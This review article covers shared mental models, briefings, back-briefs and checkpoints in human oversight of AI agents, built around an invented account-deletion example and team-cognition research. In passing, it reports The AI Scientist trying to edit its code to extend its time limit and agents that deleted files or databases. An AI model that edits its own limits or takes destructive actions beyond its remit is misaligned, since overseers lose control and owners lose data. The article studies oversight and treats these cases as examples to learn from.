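# Shared Mental Models and Briefings in the Human Oversight of AI Agents

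## Delegating a task to an AI agent and overseeing it

An AI agent is an AI system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with tools, without a person directing each step. The tools may be a web browser, a program that runs code, or a connection to a company's database. The supervisor is the person who delegates a task to the agent and is responsible for overseeing it. To oversee the work, the supervisor needs an understanding of it that is compatible with the agent's, covering what the task is for, how it will proceed, what the agent may access or change, and which events should stop the work. Researchers who study human teams call this a shared mental model, and flight crews, surgical teams and military staffs hold briefings partly to build one. Most of the evidence on briefings comes from teams of people, and it is still unclear how far it applies to a person and an AI agent.

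Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) count a system as an agent if it plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. They exclude programs that only complete lines of code as someone types. The distinction matters for oversight because an agent can make changes itself. A chatbot's bad advice about a database does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent that goes wrong may have deleted the records before anyone can step in. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention agents that deleted files and one, from the software company Replit, that erased databases.

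People have long handed actions over to machines. Drivers rely on airbags for part of their safety and on navigation apps to choose a route. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer, Passi and Singh argue that an agent extends this arrangement because its user delegates both action, the performance of the task, and discretion, the judgment about how to perform it. A supervisor who tells an agent to tidy a database delegates the deletions and also the decisions about which records count as clutter, what order to work in and what to do when a command fails.

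Permissions limit only part of the agent's discretion. The supervisor can set the agent's delegated authority, meaning the actions, resources and decisions she has permitted, for example by letting it write to only one table. The agent still has discretion over what it does within that table, and an agent with permission to delete customer accounts can delete the wrong ones.

### From goal to plan to execution

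Most current agents combine a large language model, which interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, with surrounding software that executes the steps through tools, memory and outside services. Passi and Singh, who studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, call the gap between what a user asks for and what the agent ends up doing the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent can fail in turning the goal into a plan or in executing that plan, and the two stages fail in different ways.

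When an agent turns a goal into a plan, it can misinterpret what the user wants or fill a gap in the instructions with a wrong assumption. It can also miss a dependency between sub-tasks, so that each step makes sense on its own but the sequence does not. None of these mistakes produces an error message, and a plan for the wrong goal can otherwise be sound.

While an agent carries out a plan, a tool can fail, a case can arise that the plan did not cover, or the agent can lose track of something it established earlier. It can also reach the result by a route that the user had ruled out. Passi and Singh recount a case from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing The AI Scientist, a system for automating research. The testers had set a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments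 run faster. Someone who read only the final results would have had no reason to suspect this.

The plan may also change while the agent is working. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's course of action takes shape during execution, as intermediate results redirect the plan. A supervisor who approves one plan may therefore be responsible for a different one an hour later.

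The supervisor therefore has to check both whether every command ran without error and whether those were the right commands. She can answer the second question only by referring back to the goal.

### An invented example: removing inactive accounts

The following case is invented. An online shop lets an agent remove inactive customer accounts from its database. The supervisor writes: "Remove the accounts that have been inactive for two years." By "inactive" she means no purchase and no login for two years. The agent reads "no purchase". It proposes a plan of eight steps:

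1. Back up the customer table.
2. List all accounts that have been inactive for two years.
3. Count the accounts on the list and record the number.
4. Take off the list any account with an open order or an unpaid invoice.
5. Take off the list any account that belongs to a member of staff.
6. Delete the remaining accounts in batches of 500.
7. After each batch, check that the database reports no errors.
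8. Write a summary with the number of accounts removed.

The careful plan starts with a backup, protects customers who owe money or are waiting for goods, and proceeds in batches. The supervisor reads it, sees that step 2 uses her own word, and approves. She and the agent agree on the plan's wording but have different ideas of which accounts will be removed.

Suppose that 12,000 accounts remain on the agent's list after step 5, all without a purchase in two years, but that the owners of 3,000 of them have logged in during that time, perhaps to download old receipts. The supervisor wants to delete only the 9,000 accounts with neither a purchase nor a login, but the agent will delete all 12,000. The mistake is hard to see afterwards because the agent's list includes every account she wants deleted. If she looks up a few accounts that she knows to be inactive, she will find that the agent has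 removed them. The count in step 3 helps only if she already knows roughly what the number should be. Step 7 will report no errors, because the deletions are all valid database operations.

The mistake arose before the agent ran its first command, when the goal was turned into a plan. Approval of the plan did not catch it because the person and the agent had agreed only on the wording, not on which accounts the word covered. Discussing one hard case would have exposed the difference, such as whether to keep or remove a customer who logged in last week but has bought nothing for three years.

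Failures at the other move, by contrast, would be departures from what the two agreed, and someone who compares the agent's actions with the plan has a chance of noticing them. Even with the right definition, the agent might join two tables on the wrong column and delete the wrong people's accounts, or skip the backup because it is too slow.

### Before, during and after execution

The shop's supervisor assumed that the agent knew what "inactive" means in her business, and nothing in the exchange tested that assumption. The assumption was part of her mental model of the agent. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which the person uses to explain and predict what it does. Lou and colleagues describe mental models in teams as structured representations of tasks, roles, equipment and contingencies, which develop through training together, earlier joint work,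 explicit briefings and repeated interaction.

Several practices, used at different times, can run such a test or limit the damage when nobody has run it. Before the work starts, the parties can hold a briefing, a structured exchange that sets out the goal, plan, roles, risks and conditions for stopping. In a back-brief, the party that receives the task states in its own words what it will do and why, so that misunderstandings show. The agent in the example might have written, "I will delete every account without a purchase in the past two years, including accounts whose owners still log in." The supervisor would probably have stopped it. A back-brief that repeated her phrase, "accounts inactive for two years", would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

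A checkpoint is a point during execution where work pauses until the supervisor confirms or changes the plan. Here it fits naturally between steps 5 and 6, before anything irreversible happens, but its usefulness depends on what the agent displays. A quarter of the accounts on the list qualify only under the agent's definition. If the supervisor sees ten accounts drawn at random, each with the date of its last login, the chance that at least one has a recent login is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Without the dates, she would get almost no useful information from the ten names.

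A person monitoring a run looks for deviations, which are differences between the agreed plan (the version the supervisor has accepted) and what the agent does or the state it produces. The example contains no deviations, because the agent follows its own reading of step 2. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with the wording of the plan would raise no alarm while 3,000 customers lost their accounts. Monitoring against a plan can therefore be only as good as the agreement between supervisor and agent on what the plan means.

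A debrief is a structured review, held after the work, that compares what happened with what the parties had planned. It can help them correct the next run, and sometimes this one, since the shop has a backup. But by then some customers have been locked out, and clarifying the word "inactive", which would have taken one sentence earlier, is no longer enough without restoring the backup.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, drafting plans with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, earlier research had dealt mainly with reacting during a run and evaluating after it. Passi and Singh also see a bias towards checking after the fact, both in the literature and in the products they examined.

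### Why following every step no longer works

A supervisor could in principle watch the agent and correct each step instead of building a shared understanding with it, but this is less reasonable now than when agents did small jobs. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's internal assessment for October 2026 found that agents completed 35% of research tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range without human intervention, up from 13% in March. The hours measure how long a person would need, and the agent's running time may be quite different. The figures are also OpenAI's estimates of its own work, and a task that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

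Even so, a figure from ordinary work is probably a better guide here than a benchmark score. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that agents can manage in practice. Going by the lower figure from ordinary work, agents still complete a good share of jobs that would take a person most of a working day.

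The record of a delegated task can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked the system which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A supervisor who reads everything loses most of the benefit of delegating, but she can't oversee the agents without reading some of it. She has to choose what to look at, and she can choose sensibly only if she knows what the agents are supposed to be doing and where they are likely to go wrong.

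There is some reason to think that agents need the most oversight when they use discretion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included tasks that call for judgment in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the same update found continued rapid progress on some other capabilities. These research tasks are very different from work on customer databases, but a system can still be good at carrying out steps and much weaker at choosing them.

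### What European law requires of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). The shop's agent would most likely fall into neither group.

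The article places its demands mainly on the design of the system and the way its provider supplies it. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, through measures that match its risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what the people who oversee a system must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

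- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

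For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions may apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These abilities concern the system in general, and its behaviour and output in use. None of them requires the overseer and the system to agree on what a particular task means before work begins. The shop's supervisor could have had all five abilities, including the use of a stop button, and still have approved deleting 3,000 accounts that she wanted to keep. The first ability comes closest to what would have helped her, if "limitations" includes the ways an agent may misread an instruction.

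The duty does not apply yet. The original Act set its start at 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same new dates. The regulation's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies and procedures for assessing conformity. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

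## Theory: what it means to share a mental model

The shop's supervisor and her agent agreed on the wording of a plan but had different accounts in mind. Around 1990, psychologists began to describe such gaps while studying how to train teams that must act together with little time to talk. *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993) proposed that a team is most likely to be effective when its members share four mental models. The table follows the summary of the four in *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006), with examples added from the account-removal case.

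| Model | What it covers | In the account-removal task |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technology that the team works with | How the customer table connects to orders and invoices |
| Task | Procedures, strategies, contingencies and surrounding conditions | What "inactive" means, and what to do if the backup fails |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities, norms and patterns of communication | Who decides about doubtful accounts, and when the agent must ask |
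| Team | The members' knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses | That the agent does not know how the shop's staff use certain words |

Later researchers often reduce the four models to two. The equipment and task models form the taskwork model, which is what members understand about the job. The other two form the teamwork model, which covers who does, knows and decides what. The confusion over "inactive" was a taskwork problem. If the agent had noticed the ambiguity and settled it alone while the supervisor expected it to ask, that would have been a teamwork problem.

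Similar mental models help people predict what their teammates will need. A nurse who pictures an operation much as the surgeon does can use that picture to predict what the surgeon will need next and have it ready. Bisbey et al. use surgical teams as an example and add that the members also know whom to turn to when a problem arises. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) associate the need for such anticipation with action teams, such as medical and military teams, whose members depend heavily on one another and work under time pressure. They place software design and consulting teams at the other end of the range.

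A supervisor and an agent fit neither type well. The agent can usually stop and ask, and an hour's delay seldom matters when the job is to remove old accounts. But the supervisor's attention is limited, because she delegated the task to do something else. The agent therefore has to settle many small questions without her, and she has to predict how it will settle them. Anticipation matters here too, though for a different reason than in an operating theatre.

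Sharing a mental model does not require the parties to know the same things. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, point out that a firefighter at an accident does not need the details of the injuries that the ambulance crew is treating. Telling everyone everything would also take time the team needs for the work. According to Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, members do need to understand their differences well enough to coordinate, which includes knowing who knows what. The shop's supervisor can leave the database commands to the agent, but she has to tell it which customers she is willing to lose.

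### Agreement and accuracy

Two parties can hold the same model and both be wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish similarity, how closely the members' models match each other, from accuracy, how closely each model matches a correct standard. Suppose the supervisor and the agent had both understood "inactive" as no purchase and no login for two years, but some of those customers held five-year guarantees that the shop could honour only through their accounts. They would have agreed, and the agent would have deleted accounts the shop needed. A back-brief would not have revealed the mistake, because the agent would have repeated it and the supervisor would have recognised it as what she meant.

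If every member's model is highly accurate, the models must also be similar, because they all match the same standard. But similar models can all be inaccurate. In a study of 71 infantry teams of the Singapore Armed Forces, Lim and Klein found that similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.57 for taskwork models and 0.53 for teamwork models. Teams whose members agreed more thus tended to be more accurate, but the correlations were weak enough that some teams could still have agreed on errors.

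Measuring the accuracy of a mental model requires a standard to compare it with. Lim and Klein used the average of three army captains' models. Even these experts' models differed, with an average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork. A plane's flight characteristics are the same whatever the crew believes, but some matters have no outside standard. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this literature, gives the example of passing on the right in a hallway, where it matters only that everyone does the same.

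Delegated work involves both kinds of question. The supervisor is the authority on which customers she wants to keep, so the agent's model should move towards hers. How the database stores guarantees is a matter of fact, and the agent's model may be more accurate than hers because the agent can inspect the tables. An exchange before the work starts therefore has to let each correct the other.

The review also lists measures that allow for specialised roles. A researcher can test members only on their own part of the job, test them on one another's parts, or check whether at least one member knows each important fact. Perceived mutual understanding instead measures how far members believe they agree. In the shop that belief was strong but mistaken, and the supervisor was confident enough that she saw no reason to ask another question.

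### Measuring how much two people share

The usual method starts with a list of concepts. Each participant rates how closely every pair is related, often on a scale from 1 to 7. A list of *n* concepts makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so each soldier in Lim and Klein's study made 91 ratings for 14 statements about the team's tasks and equipment, and another 91 for 14 statements about teamwork.

A program called Pathfinder then turns each person's ratings into a network. It treats the ratings as distances, with smaller numbers for more closely related concepts, and keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter. In Lim and Klein's example, concepts A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. The route from A to C through B has length 4, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. The remaining links show roughly how the person organises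 the subject.

The same procedure can compare the shop's supervisor with her agent if both rate the distances between five concepts: "inactive account", "purchase", "login", "deletion" and "backup". In this invented example, the supervisor puts "inactive account" at distance 1 from both "purchase" and "login", and puts "purchase" and "login" at distance 4 from each other. Pathfinder drops the direct link between "purchase" and "login" because the route through "inactive account" is shorter, with length 2. The agent puts "inactive account" at distance 1 from "purchase", "purchase" at distance 2 from "login" (customers log in to buy things), and "inactive account" at distance 5 from "login". In the agent's network, Pathfinder drops the direct link between "inactive account" and "login" because the route through "purchase" has length 3. Both networks also link "inactive account" with "deletion",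 and "deletion" with "backup".

The closeness of two networks is the average of their concepts' scores. A concept's score is the number of links from it that appear in both networks, divided by the number of distinct links from it that appear in either.

| Concept | Supervisor links it to | Agent links it to | Common / distinct | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive account | purchase, login, deletion | purchase, deletion | 2/3 | 0.67 |
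| Purchase | inactive account | inactive account, login | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Login | inactive account | purchase | 0/2 | 0.00 |
| Deletion | inactive account, backup | inactive account, backup | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| Backup | deletion | deletion | 1/1 | 1.00 |

The average is (0.67 + 0.50 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5, or about 0.63. *Pathfinder Networks*, a Q&A page about the Pathfinder software, attributes this measure to Goldsmith and his colleagues. It adds that the software calculates a simpler ratio for the whole network, the number of links in both networks divided by the number in at least one. Here that ratio is 3/5, or 0.60. Lim and Klein used the simpler ratio, and their soldiers' networks had an average similarity of only 0.20.

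For a supervisor, the row for login is more useful than the average because it shows which concept the two organise differently. If nobody had put login on the list, both networks would consist of the same three links and closeness would be 1. Such measures share this weakness, since researchers can find only the differences they think to ask about. The 2022 review also warns that a question can change the model it is meant to measure, by drawing attention to something the person had not considered. This is a nuisance in an experiment but would be welcome in a briefing, because a supervisor who had to rate "inactive account" against "login" would probably have noticed that her instruction never mentioned logins.

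Relatedness ratings also capture only part of what someone believes. A link between deletion and backup, for example, does not record which should come first. Other methods collect more detail, and *Evaluating shared mental model measures* compares three methods using 96 pairs of students who played a flight simulator together. Each student rated how related pairs of eight concepts were, put the concepts in the order the mission required, and rated how strongly each concept increased or decreased each of the others. If the methods measured the same thing, pairs who scored as similar on one should have scored as similar on the others. However, the order scores were unrelated to the other two, and the relatedness and cause scores were only weakly correlated, with a correlation of magnitude 0.26. Changing the formula for similarity made less difference than changing the kind of judgment the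 students made. A claim that two parties "share a mental model" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers asked them to judge.

### Sharing as giving the same answers

Ratings and networks were made for people, and it is unclear what an agent's ratings would reveal about how it will act. Jonker and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining sharing in terms of a set of relevant questions, *Q*. A model *M* is shared to the extent *θ* (a number from 0 to 1) if each party has a model that covers all the subjects in *Q* and produces the same answers as *M* to at least a fraction *θ* of the questions.

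In the shop example, let *M* be the supervisor's own understanding, and let *Q* be the set of questions about whether to delete each of the 12,000 accounts on the agent's list. The supervisor answers "delete" for 9,000 and "keep" for 3,000, while the agent answers "delete" for all of them. Their answers match on 9,000 of the 12,000 questions, so they share the model to the extent 0.75. If *Q* had included only the questions of whether to make a backup, exclude staff and work in batches, the result would have been 1.

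The definition suits a machine because it concerns answers, regardless of what produces them. The supervisor may picture a particular customer while the agent computes a sequence of words, but both can answer the same question. The definition also helps the supervisor choose what to ask. She can't ask about all 12,000 accounts, so she should ask about cases where two reasonable readings of her instruction would give different answers, such as a customer who logs in but does not buy.

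Jonker and colleagues also divide a model into components and weight each by its relevance to the task. The weights add up to 1, and overall sharedness is the weighted sum of the components' values. If the shop's two parties agree fully on the backup procedure and the exclusions, and their agreement on the meaning of "inactive" is 0.75, equal weights give about 0.92. With a weight of 0.8 on the meaning of "inactive" and 0.1 on each of the others, the result is 0.80. Someone has to choose the weights by judging what could go wrong.

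A small pilot experiment supports the idea that relevance depends on the task. Jonker and colleagues programmed teams of three simulated robots to fetch coloured blocks in a set order. Teams finished fastest when the robots told one another both where the blocks were and which ones they intended to fetch. Sharing only one of the two helped when some colours appeared twice in the order, but was no better than sharing nothing when all six colours were different. The experiment involved no people, and the robots reported truthfully and accepted every report, so it shows only that a small change in the task can change the value of sharing a given piece of knowledge.

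The definition has a gap that matters for oversight. An agent may answer a question about an account one way and later treat the account another way. Agreement in answers is evidence about future actions, but establishing how good that evidence is requires comparing the agent's answers with its actions.

### How common ground forms in conversation

Measures of sharing describe a state at one moment. Clark and Brennan, in *Grounding in Communication* (1991), explain how people reach that state. Common ground is what the parties know and know they share, and grounding is the work of adding to it. Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding it. The contribution is complete when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

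A nod or an "okay" is weaker evidence of understanding than a reply that makes sense only if the listener has understood. Clark and Brennan also observe that people choose the form of evidence to suit what they want to ground. Repeating the words back works well for a telephone number, because the exact digits matter. To settle which thing someone is referring to, people often describe it another way. The shop's agent copied the supervisor's phrase into its plan, which confirmed the wording, but she needed a different description to check which thing the agent was referring to.

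How much evidence of understanding is enough depends on the purpose. An irreversible deletion calls for more than a draft email does. People also try to minimize their combined effort, so a speaker will often say something rough and rely on the listener to query it, rather than compose a perfect sentence. This fails if the listener does not ask. According to Lindley and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Shaikh and colleagues found that language models produced fewer of these grounding acts than people did, and appeared to presume common ground instead. Newer models may do better, but a supervisor who expects the agent to ask questions should tell it to.

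Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, apply Clark's later work to military systems. They divide common ground by source into what the parties bring with them, what has happened between them so far, and what they both perceive in the current situation. In their example, an operator and an agent are watching an airspace together. The agent wants to send a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one, but the operator wants to send it on patrol. This disagreement could come from any of the three sources. The agent may be following an old rule that new tactics have replaced, the operator may have said earlier that the unknown aircraft was harmless, or the operator may not have seen it on the screen. Each cause needs a different repair, and repeating the order would not fix any of them.

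Wray and colleagues think the most serious problems for people and machines are the first source and differences in perception. They describe an operator who makes a rule about "fast-moving threats" for an agent that has no definition of the phrase. A rule about "inactive accounts" can cause the same problem in an office.

### Commitments and shared plans

Common ground does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. Cohen and Levesque, in *Teamwork* (1991), argued that joint commitment distinguishes a group acting together from individuals who happen to do compatible things, as a convoy differs from ordinary traffic. The members mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal, they all want to reach it, and they stay committed until they mutually believe that they have reached it, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds.

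The word "mutually" is important. If one member privately discovers that the goal is impossible, she may stop pursuing it, since nobody can be committed to what they know can't happen. But she then acquires a new goal of making the others aware that it is impossible. On this theory, the duty to report is therefore part of acting together and doesn't need a separate rule of politeness.

In the shop, if the disk is full and the agent can't make the backup, removing the accounts in the agreed way has become impossible. The agent should tell the supervisor rather than stop silently or go ahead without a backup. The third condition is easier to overlook. Perhaps she wanted the accounts gone because the shop was moving to a smaller database, and halfway through the job the agent finds a notice that the move is off. The agent can recognise that the notice matters, and report it to her, only if her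 briefing gave the reason for removing the accounts as well as the goal.

*Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) presents SharedPlans, a theory of what it takes for a group to share a plan. In this theory, a "recipe" is a way of doing something, made up of smaller actions and the constraints on them. A group has a full shared plan when its members mutually believe in a recipe, each part has a member or subgroup that intends to carry it out and is able to, and the others intend that those parts succeed. This last intention gives members a reason to help one another and avoid interfering. Members don't need to know the recipes for parts assigned to others, but they must believe that whoever is responsible has one.

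Groups seldom have a full plan when they begin, so Grosz and Kraus also define partial shared plans, in which the members have settled some of the recipe and are committed to working out the rest. This describes most delegated work better than a finished list of steps does. Step 2 of the shop's eight steps contained a choice of recipe that the two had not made together, although the list looked complete. If either of them had marked the step as unfinished, they would have had a reason to return to it.

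The theory also allows for contracting out, in which one party gets another to perform an action without the two planning it together. A supervisor can use an agent this way, and for a small, reversible job she probably should. She then has less basis for predicting how the agent will handle surprises, so she has to rely more on limiting what it can access and checking the result.

### From theory to design requirements

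Klein, Woods and colleagues turned these ideas into demands on machines in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). In shortened form, an agent that works jointly with people has to:

1. enter a basic compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards the shared goal and to keep common ground in repair;
2. model the other participants' intentions and actions;
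3. be predictable to them, as they must be to it;
4. accept direction;
5. make its status and intentions obvious;
6. notice and interpret the signals that others give of theirs;
7. negotiate over goals;
8. plan in a way that lets people take part;
9. help to manage everyone's attention;
10. help to keep the cost of coordination down.

Several of these demands conflict. An agent that constantly displays its intentions may use up the attention it is supposed to protect, and one that adapts to its supervisor's habits may become harder for her to predict. The list does not include a rule for balancing the demands, and the right balance for deleting accounts will differ from the one for sorting holiday photographs.

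Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues offer a procedure for working this out in *Coactive Design* (2014). They start from interdependence, the points where one party's work depends on the other's or could benefit from it. A designer breaks the task into parts and asks, for each part, who can do it alone, who needs help, and who could manage alone but could still benefit from help. The designer then provides three properties for each interdependence. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means that each acts consistently enough for the other to rely on it when planning. Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

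An interdependence analysis of the shop's plan would flag step 2, where the agent can run the query alone but depends on the supervisor to determine which customers matter. Observability would require the list to show the date of each account's last login. Predictability would require the agent to state in advance how it will treat someone who logs in without buying. Directability would let the supervisor change the definition and have the agent redo the list.

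### Explaining a plan by changing the listener's model

An agent can explain an odd-looking plan to its supervisor more briefly if it knows what she believes, because it can leave out the reasons she already knows. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot working with people needs a model of the person and a model of what the person expects of the robot. In one of the paper's scenarios, a robot knows that its partner needs a medical kit and that she doesn't know where to find one. The robot can't deliver its own kit, so it leaves the kit in the hallway where it expects her to pass and tells her that it is there.

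In the same year Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues used such models to define explanation, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The basic method, in its strictest version, runs as follows:

1. The agent finds the best plan according to its own model of the task.
2. It evaluates that plan in its estimate of the person's model. If the plan is also the best one there, it has nothing to explain.
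3. If some other plan looks better there, the agent lists the differences between the two models.
4. It applies these differences to its estimate of the person's model, trying the smallest sets first, until its own plan comes out best.
5. It tells the person the differences in that set and leaves out the rest.

Suppose the shop's supervisor wonders why the agent wants to delete accounts in batches of 500 when a single command would be simpler. The agent's model contains four facts that hers lacks: a single large deletion would lock the customer table and stop sales while it ran, staff accounts are in the same table as customers' accounts, the shop closes for maintenance at two every morning, and the nightly backup occupies the table throughout that closure. The agent tries adding each fact alone to her model and finds that only the one about locking makes batches the best plan. It therefore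 explains only that a single command would stop sales while it runs.

The smallest explanation can fail once the supervisor learns more. If she later finds out about the nightly closure, a single command at two in the morning will look better to her than the batches, and the agent will have to explain its choice again. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also define an explanation that no further fact from the agent's model can overturn. Here it consists of the facts about locking and the nightly backup. Searching for an explanation can take a lot of computation, because *n* differences form 2*ⁿ* possible sets. Four differences give 16 sets and twenty give more than a million, although a good search method avoids trying most of them.

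Two assumptions limit the method's use for oversight. First, it assumes that the person's model should change to fit the agent's. That is right when the agent knows more, as it may about table locks, but for the meaning of "inactive" the agent's model should change to fit the supervisor's. An honest explanation ("I count an account as inactive if it has made no purchase") would still be useful, because it would show the supervisor what to correct. Second, the method relies on the agent's estimate of her model and produces an explanation only when the plan looks wrong in that estimate. The shop's agent did not know that she used "inactive" differently, so it would have estimated that the plan already made sense to her and explained nothing.

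### Whether stored knowledge is the right place to look

Cooke, Gorman and colleagues challenge the whole approach in *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013). They hold that team cognition is something a team does, in its exchanges and adjustments. They argue that researchers should measure it at the level of the team and in the context of its work, because adding up what each member knows misses it. Two crews may score the same on how similar their members' mental models are, while only one passes information to the right person at the right moment. In a team of specialists, high similarity may not be desirable.

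Lindley and colleagues combine the two views. They use shared mental models to explain which knowledge matters, and grounding and other interaction to explain how people establish, use and rebuild it. That seems right for delegation, but stored understanding matters more there than in a crew. Crew members talk constantly and can correct one another within seconds, whereas an agent may work for hours between two messages, relying on what it and its supervisor understood when they last spoke. Each of the few exchanges therefore has to correct more misunderstandings. A supervisor can apply the objection by looking at the exchange itself. If the agent produced a plan for an irreversible job without asking a single question, she has reason to be suspicious even before she knows what it misunderstood.

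In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman objected to the idea that people carry out plans as a computer carries out a program. Someone taking a canoe through rapids may plan a route from the bank, but once in the water depends on skill and on what the current does. The plan is a resource for getting into a good position, but it does not determine the strokes. Suchman had also filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system inferred what the users were doing from a built-in plan and the few actions its sensors registered, such as opening a cover or pressing a button. It could not detect their talk or puzzled looks, so it could go on giving instructions for a procedure they had misunderstood several steps earlier.

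Suchman's point applies to current agents even though they are programs, because they choose each step partly based on what the last one produced. An agreed plan can still be useful for oversight, but a deviation from it means something different. An agent that cuts its batches from 500 accounts to 100 because the database has slowed down has left the plan but is probably still serving the plan's purpose. A supervisor who treats the plan as a resource will look into the change and judge it against the goal.

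The objection also applies to written plans that remain in use after circumstances change. Lindley and colleagues observe that an agent can keep using a goal or decision from a stored file after its significance has changed for the people involved. They describe joint work as a cycle in which collaborators build a shared understanding, act on it, diverge in their understanding and rebuild it. Their framework is based on two studies of teams and their own experience, and they have not yet tested it prospectively. It still suggests that a plan needs a review date as well as approval.

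### Whether an agent can share a model at all

A more basic doubt is that an agent has no mental model to share. Lindley and colleagues answer by using "understand" operationally, to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces, without any claim about subjective comprehension. The definition by answers works in the same way. This reply is sufficient for oversight, which depends on whether the supervisor can predict the agent. However, while one sensible answer from a colleague usually justifies assuming that she understands similar cases too, that inference is less secure with an agent, and the supervisor should test more cases before relying on it.

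Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, go further and conclude that autonomous systems can't generate shared awareness of a situation with people. They give three reasons. Such systems lack requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to match the situations that may arise. They can't reason about what would have happened otherwise. They also have no algedonic feedback, a signal like pain or pleasure that marks things as going badly or well. The first reason is a matter of degree, since a system may have enough responses for a narrow job and too few for a battlefield. The second looks weaker for language-model agents, which can at least answer a question such as "What would you have done if the backup had failed?" People can then test whether the answer matches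 what the agent would do. The third may well hold, and it is a good reason for people to set stopping conditions in advance rather than count on the agent to sense trouble. Even if all three hold, a supervisor doesn't need full shared awareness, only compatible expectations about the cases that matter in her task.

Researchers also disagree about whether to call an AI system a "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word misleads users about what a machine can do, and that designers should prefer terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the person remains in control. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sees merit in this argument but keeps the term. It argues that people and AI systems can depend on one another in a common task, as soldiers have long depended on working animals, and that the criteria for a good teammate give designers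 a goal. It also rejects the assumption that calling people and AI systems a team makes them equal in responsibility or authority.

Much of the theory applies whichever word one prefers. Similarity, accuracy, observability and predictability describe relations between two parties' expectations and actions, and a supervisor can examine them in a tool. Joint commitment is harder to apply to an agent. Between people, the duty to report an impossible goal rests partly on each being able to hold the other to account. An agent can't answer for a broken commitment, and the supervisor remains responsible if it doesn't report a failed backup. Developers therefore have to build reporting into the agent, and somebody has to test it by making a backup fail on purpose and watching what the agent does.

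## Experiments with human teams

Theory predicts that teams perform better when their members understand their work in compatible ways. Many studies test this by correlating the similarity of members' mental models with team performance. A correlation could mean that agreement helps, but able or experienced people might both agree more and perform better. Other researchers change something for some of the teams, such as the briefing before the work, and compare their results with those of the rest. If they choose those teams at random, a difference in results is good evidence that the change caused it.

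### Similar models and better performance

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues had 56 pairs of students fly missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. The researchers compared the partners' taskwork and teamwork models using networks built from each student's ratings. Pairs with more similar models of either kind later worked together better, and pairs that worked together better also performed better. Once the researchers controlled for coordination, cooperation and communication, similarity had no further relation to performance.

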